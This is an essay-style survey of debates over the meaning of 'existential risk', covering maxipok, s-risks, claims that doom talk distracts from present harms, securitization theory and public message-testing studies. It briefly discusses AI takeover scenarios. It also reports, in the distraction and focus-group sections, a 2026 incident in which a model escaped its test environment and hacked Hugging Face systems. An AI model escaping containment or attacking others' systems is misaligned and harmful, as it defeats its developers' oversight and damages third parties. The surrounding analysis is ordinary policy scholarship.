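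A civilization that reached a certain moral standard might keep improving until it was nearly perfect. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing goals.

There might be a limit to how good a future can be. In one thought experiment, a hundred billion happy, free people live on a restored Earth, and no better future seems worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. If that world is close to the limit, many other futures might be too. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be. About 10²² star systems are reachable, and if torment in all of them would be correspondingly worse than torment in one, even a tiny chance of it could outweigh everything good. Survival would then have negative expected value, which would undermine the case for maxipok.

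**The best use of resources might be vastly better than any other.** If so, a future that missed it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light or sound grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best use is that much better.

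They add that different groups may divide space among themselves. If only some used their resources well, the future's value could lie anywhere between nearly nothing and nearly the best possible, depending on how much of space those groups held. Someone who is unsure whether the forecast should have two separate peaks or one peak in the middle, and who averages the two, also gets a substantial chance of a middling future.

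Maxipok could also be right if only catastrophes had lasting effects, but MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. They would replace the focus on existential risk with a focus on "grand challenges", meaning problems where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the earlier example, a preventable democratic decline would count as a grand challenge if roughly one in 185 such declines became permanent.

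Part of this disagreement comes from the definition of existential risk. A future worth 10% of the best feasible one counts as survival in MacAskill's model. But if nobody could ever improve that future, it could be a flawed realization under Bostrom's 2013 definition, and preventing it would reduce existential risk. By Greaves's test it might not be a catastrophe, because people who already expected a future worth 10% would have lost nothing. The world government example doesn't depend on this ambiguity, since nobody calls a loss of 5% existential.

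### Replies on behalf of maxipok

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument posted for discussion in January 2026, objects that a rule of thumb can't be false. Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so critics should ask how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi instead test the much stronger claim that, in the most important decisions, any action with close to the best overall effect must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. One counterexample refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that altruists would do better with a different rule.

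The same commenter defends a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that make the future worse reduce its value to less than a tenth of what it could have been. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them. Dividing space between good and bad civilizations would be an exception. Neither side has evidence about how common such exceptions are.

Another commenter worries that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. This is a practical advantage of a rule that requires only an OK outcome, but the advantage is weaker when governments disagree about whether an outcome is OK, as they might about a world government.

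It may also be hard to know what improves the future. In the discussion of MacAskill's 2025 essay, one participant gives the example of legal rights for digital minds. These rights could protect digital minds from abuse, but they might soon outnumber people and leave humanity with no power. Preventing extinction looks safer by comparison. Another participant replies that survival isn't reliably good either, since the future might contain enormous numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. MacAskill expects wild animals to be a tiny fraction of future minds, but accepts both participants' general points.

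These replies support keeping maxipok as a default when an action reduces the risk of catastrophe and has no serious side effects, but they don't support using it to choose a permanent form of government.

### Did funders and AI companies change their priorities?

Hutchinson believes that longtermists have moved some of their attention from human extinction to extreme concentrations of power. She suggests several possible reasons: alignment now looks more promising, AI progress has been gradual enough for people to plan to seize control of it, and American government is in a worse state than people expected. She also mentions social causes, such as the wish to cooperate with newcomers who find a power grab more plausible than extinction. None of these reasons involves a new definition of existential risk, and Bostrom's 2002 list of such risks already included a permanent dictatorship.

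In a comment, MacAskill reports a survey of 16 people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among areas for a talented person to work on, misaligned AI second, and biological risks fifth out of nine. He warns that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He also estimates that AI safety still receives ten to a hundred times as much money and labor as concentration of power does, after adjusting for quality, so opinions may have changed more than the allocation of resources.

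Renaming an AI program did not obviously change what one major funder supported either. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" would become "Navigating Transformative AI". Neither name contains the word "existential". The vast majority of the work the program funded was still aimed at preventing catastrophes. According to the excerpts in *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, one reason for the change was that some people had wrongly thought the funder opposed AI or technological progress in general.

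The funder now called Coefficient Giving uses the broader term "Global Catastrophic Risks" for the division that covers AI and biosecurity, as the introduction to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) shows. That label doesn't show how much money goes to preventing extinction and how much to preventing disasters that people could survive. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* that AI no longer fits comfortably into "Existential Risk" or any of effective altruism's other traditional categories. If so, a growing share of the work falls outside the definitions.

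No public record appears to link a change in an AI company's research priorities to a change in how it defines existential risk. Researchers could test for a link by classifying an organization's grants or projects by the outcome each was meant to prevent, then comparing the years before and after it adopted a new definition. They would also have to account for developments in AI over the same period, since new evidence could change both the definition and the spending.

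### Alternative terms

According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch uses "existential risk" only for extinction and "existential safety" for preserving existence. The term "extinction risk" would be even clearer, because readers wouldn't need to know which definition of "existential" the writer had chosen.

Even "extinction" is ambiguous unless the writer says what would go extinct. MacAskill sees a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, partly because AI systems that took over would probably spread there themselves. He also thinks the human species would probably outlive a takeover, since keeping some people alive would take the AIs almost no resources. Another commenter finds the arguments for human extinction after a takeover compelling. In *Discussion Thread*, part of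 an online debate on whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the future, a participant classed most work on AI risk as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, "even if all the humans die". Somebody else assumed he had read the voting scale backward, a misunderstanding that the term "human extinction" would have prevented.

"Omnicide", the killing of everyone, is more vivid and leaves little doubt about the outcome. It fits extinction caused by an AI that kills all humans better than extinction caused by an asteroid or by people no longer having children. It doesn't cover permanent dictatorship, and writers could stretch it too, for instance by calling mass unemployment "the omnicide of artists".

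"S-risk", short for suffering risk, usually means the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering that has occurred on Earth. An s-risk depends on the absolute amount of suffering, while an existential catastrophe is a loss relative to what the future could have been, so an s-risk is not necessarily an existential risk. For example, a civilization of countless happy minds could lose little of its potential and still contain a small minority whose total suffering exceeded all the suffering in history.

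| Outcome | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies painlessly, with no successors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone dies, and flourishing AIs take over | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A permanent dictatorship loses 60% of the future's value | No | At the 50% threshold | Depends on its size and cruelty |
| Torment spreads across many star systems and never ends | No | Yes | Yes |
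| A flourishing galaxy has a vast suffering minority | No | No | Yes |
| Democracy declines and recovers | No | No | No |

A separate term for risks of extreme suffering, "s-risks," is useful because people who care most about preventing suffering may see painless extinction and permanent torment as completely different problems. If both are called "existential," a fundraiser could mention torment to attract supporters and then spend their money on preventing extinction. "Hellish existential catastrophe" would describe outcomes that are both existential catastrophes and s-risks, though it is a longer phrase. How much priority s-risks deserve also depends on how likely they are. One reply to *Against Maxipok* argues that few future lives would be worse than death if people could choose to end them, although somebody might deliberately create suffering to blackmail altruists. The first point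 would not apply to digital minds that can't switch themselves off.

Naming each outcome avoids most of these problems. "A 2% risk of human extinction and a 3% risk of permanent world dictatorship" is far more informative than "a 5% existential risk", and a forecaster could check many of the details. Researchers would still want a collective term for discussing what these outcomes have in common.

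Anyone who keeps "existential risk" for that purpose should define it, in line with Cremer and Kemp's advice that scholars openly acknowledge their moral and empirical assumptions. The definition should say who has to survive, how much value must be lost, whether the loss must be permanent, and what the loss is measured against. The last part affects how one of Torres's examples is classified. In it, medicine cures the major diseases within a decade, life expectancy reaches 95, and technology then stands still for a billion years. Bostrom would count this as permanent stagnation. A commenter who reserves "existential catastrophe" for a permanent fall far below present-day conditions calls it a disappointment at most. The same commenter would count permanently losing the ability to settle space, because that would make extinction inevitable.

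## Effects of the wording on public debate

Most people encounter the term "existential risk" in a headline or a speech, where nobody defines it. Critics say that talk of existential risk distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, or prepares people to accept emergency powers. Campaigners disagree about whether using the term broadly would unite people with different worries or make them stop believing warnings about AI.

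### The distraction argument

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set out the case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, partly in reply to that year's statement on extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders also have limited capacity.
2. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.
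3. Extinction is so severe that it can seem more important than any other danger, however unlikely it is.
4. Making extinction from AI a global priority will therefore divert effort from surveillance, biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs.

They add that rules against one danger can hinder work on another. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help prevent a rogue system, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

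Richards and colleagues claim that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms, while work on present harms doesn't get in the way of preventing extinction. Some of their concessions weaken this claim. They accept that research on detecting manipulative AI is useful in the short term, whatever its original purpose, and that talk of rogue superintelligence at least gets policymakers interested in AI safety. Their argument also depends on their view that extinction is extremely unlikely. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would consider the attention to extinction overdue.

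### Do warnings about extinction reduce other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk from AI change what individuals worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

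Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
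|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sign of distraction. It was not quite statistically significant after the correction (P = 0.051), and it disappeared in Study 3, which had more participants. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than about 0.2 is unlikely. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

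*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The caution is justified, because participants can rate every harm as serious without having to choose between them, while a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after people had read a few headlines, not after years of news coverage.

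### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but says that distraction in agendas, funding and regulation remains an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

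Institutions have paid attention to existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the British summit of 2023, more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2024, and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed and its governor vetoed. These examples don't show what the same politicians and donors would otherwise have done. Kamala Harris even used the summit as an occasion to argue for more attention to present harms.

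The content of AI regulation is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticizes existing rules for dealing piecemeal with privacy, discrimination, consumer safety and similar matters, and for not treating AI as an existential threat. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat* makes the same criticism of the European Union's AI Act. So lawmakers had not abandoned present harms, although they might have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

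According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article argues that even the usual contrast between distant and immediate harms overlooks much of what people in the global South face, such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models.

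News outlets have published both alarmist and dismissive pieces about existential risk from AI. Hoes and Gilardi cite research suggesting that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and a similarly dismissive *Washington Post* article a week later.

A direct test of whether the warnings of 2023 distracted from present harms would count hearings, grants and news stories about those harms before and after the warnings. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as distraction, because interest in all AI issues grew at the same time. Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, all about present harms, and 30 the next year, half about present harms and half about extinction. Each side could claim that the figures prove it right, because the number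 of hearings on present harms rose from 10 to 15 while their share fell from 100% to 50%.

The wording can also distract from who is to blame. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that people treat AI as so unprecedented that ordinary legal duties seem not to apply. Its example is a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Talk of a "rogue" AI, it says, made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the machine's behavior. This danger is real, but both descriptions can be true, because a model can behave in ways nobody intended while its developer remains responsible for containing it.

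### Securitization: a claim to exceptional measures

Richards and colleagues ask why anyone who finds extinction from AI plausible doesn't want to outlaw the chips or bomb the data centers. Their question assumes that an existential threat justifies nearly anything. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde studied how such justifications work. They called the process securitization, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains its parts:

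1. Someone with authority declares that a thing with a claim to survival, the "referent object", faces an urgent existential threat.
2. The speaker says that normal politics can't deal with it and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, force or the suspension of civil rights.
3. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts or rejects the claim.

In securitization theory, a speaker who presents something as an existential threat has made only a "securitizing move" if the audience rejects the claim. The theory explains how a threat comes to justify emergency powers, but leaves open how dangerous the threat is. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, but since 2001 governments have securitized terrorism and treated road deaths as an ordinary problem. Some critics think the climate crisis is so serious that governments should securitize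 it, and a person who expects AI to kill everyone could say the same of AI.

In securitization theory, the referent object is the thing at risk. It can be a state, an industry or a national identity, so the theory uses "existential" in the relative sense. But using the word is not enough to securitize an issue, which also requires a call for emergency measures. Accountants who fear for their profession rarely call for measures such as suspending civil rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, on the "existential threat" from runaway AI, but he was asking for a model of governance, which is fairly ordinary politics.

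Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied securitization theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations, CNN and the *New York Times*. They found two styles of argument in the government texts. In threat-based texts, officials name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action. In risk-based texts, they describe diffuse dangers and propose precautions within normal regulation, as President Biden mostly did in his 2023 executive order on AI. Technical organizations tended to present AI as a threat to all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization.

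The researchers also counted how often passages on one theme overlapped with passages on another.

| Theme | Overlaps with "catastrophic" | Overlaps with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 |

In these texts, talk of catastrophe appeared alongside control and regulation, while military language appeared alongside talk of an enemy. This is evidence against the fear that any mention of catastrophe leads to emergency powers, though the sample is small and the researchers chose it for its relevance to security. They conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policy than fighting threats. This is plausible, but an analysis of texts can't establish what the policies achieved.

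Groups that call AI an existential threat may want opposite policies. An official who thinks a rival's lead in AI threatens the nation's survival will want to build faster and in secret, while a scientist who thinks superintelligence threatens humanity will want everyone to slow down and share information. A government that agrees AI is an existential threat still has to choose between these policies. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses this part of the theory to criticize *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

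*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) describes a similar pattern in policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China. Their rhetoric has converged, but their institutions turn it into different practices. If more groups make the claim of existential risk, it may lose its force, since a government can't treat every policy as an exception. Alternatively, leaders may use several supposed threats to accumulate emergency powers. The theory allows for both outcomes, and studies of AI have not yet tested which is more common.

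*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that abstract threats from AI are easier to securitize because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. Its examples include restrictions on visas for Chinese AI researchers. This may be true of officials, but message tests suggest that voters are harder to convince of an abstract danger than a concrete one.

### What people make of the terms

In *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults how much they liked several phrases. One group saw only the phrases, another saw only descriptions of them, and a third saw both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, which mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology.

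Nearly every phrase scored lower alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers. Rethink Priorities suggests that they may not have known what the phrases meant. A sentence of explanation may therefore matter more than the choice of term. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular even without a description, but "existential security" was not.

In a separate test with about 1,400 Americans, the researchers described eight causes in either moderate or more controversial terms. The controversial versions were generally less popular, but a warning that pandemics could threaten "the destruction of humanity" did not appear to reduce support. Such reactions are hard to predict. Four of the six prediction markets that Rethink Priorities set up on its findings favored the wrong answer.

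These tests measured liking, not understanding. Researchers could measure understanding by showing people a list of outcomes, such as human extinction, a permanent dictatorship and a rigged election, and asking which ones "existential risk" covers. Other groups would answer the same question about "extinction risk" and "catastrophic risk". Without such a test, nobody knows how many people think of extinction when a speaker uses "existential risk" to mean something wider.

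Even the plain word "extinction" leaves room for disagreement about priorities. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36%, or about 9% of the public, said that other problems mattered more, often climate change. Other polling by Rethink Priorities suggests that AI worries the public substantially less than nuclear weapons or climate change, though it is not a wholly niche concern. People can evidently agree with the statement while worrying more about other dangers.

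A text's subject may also matter more than its style. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 718 Americans read neutral articles that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms, and found little or no difference in their views. Another 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and their views shifted substantially. This suggests that a warning can change opinions in one sitting, though the experiment didn't compare "existential risk" with other terms.

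### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better than those about existential risk, so naming a particular way in which people could die may help.

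The method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction rank low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, which gives them a reason to find out what works but also a stake in the strategy they recommend.

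A British trial had a similar result. In March 2026 the research organization Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. According to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab had planned the work for campaigners and funders to use.

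Polls are less clear about whether fear of losing control to AI is growing. The forum post says concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues say it stayed at around 60%. Both cite the same organization, the Seismic Foundation, so the difference may come from the questions they compared.

A real event may persuade people more than any choice of words. *Topline AI-related findings* reports on focus groups that the polling firm Engagious held with liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the script described the Hugging Face incident instead, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering.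 Engagious had also made other changes to the script, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

### Coalition or cynicism

Engagious's most successful script covered jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children first, then the escaped model, and then threats to humanity. It worked with men and women of both ideologies. This is the best available evidence that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones can support the same campaign. Listeners also liked the proposed safeguards, such as government testing and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

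Some researchers also offer intellectual support for the alliance. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against dividing AI safety sharply into one field for existential risks and another for everything else. Kasirzadeh hopes that her account of accumulating harms will reconcile the two camps, and Richards and colleagues regret the split between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Using the same term could remind both groups of the interests they share. Waging Nonviolence (2025) observes that protests against particular AI harms are still local and have not joined into a larger movement.

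A campaign can cover many kinds of harm without broadening the definition of "existential risk". The Engagious script put different harms in order without treating them as the same kind of harm. It also included something close to the existentialist sense of "existential", the complaint that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better than the complaint that it makes people dumber. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published by Current Affairs in autumn 2026, takes a similar approach. It says that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm "whether or not" it causes extinction, and objects to giving private companies so much power over the future. A reader can agree without deciding how likely extinction is or whether every catastrophic harm is existential.

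In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on the public. He argued that companies had "groomed" people to accept their warnings by presenting AI as a creation of genius too powerful for anyone else to understand. Ball thinks critics should therefore challenge the framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

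A story can be true even if it benefits a company, so Ball's argument gives little reason to revise an estimate of the risk. Ball also has to explain why Hinton and Coxon left AI companies before speaking out. He answers that the industry now seems to believe its own myth. He makes a stronger point when he asks why the public should trust people who build a technology to judge its dangers. Many people already distrust them. In the Seismic Foundation's poll, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

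That distrust concerns the speakers, and evidence that overuse of "existential" itself causes cynicism is much harder to find. An experiment could give two groups the same text about five AI harms, from biased loans to human extinction, but call all five existential in the first group's version and only extinction existential in the second's. If the broad use breeds cynicism, the first group should trust the writer less and take extinction less seriously. If it builds coalitions, which could happen at the same time, the first group should be more willing to support action on all five harms.

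A coalition could also split when its members' demands diverge. According to the forum post, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organizing against data centers, mostly because of water use, noise and electricity bills. A company might satisfy one of these groups by building somewhere else, but that would not address the concern of an ally who joined because the data center might train a dangerous AI. If both had called their cause "existential", they might not have noticed the difference until then.
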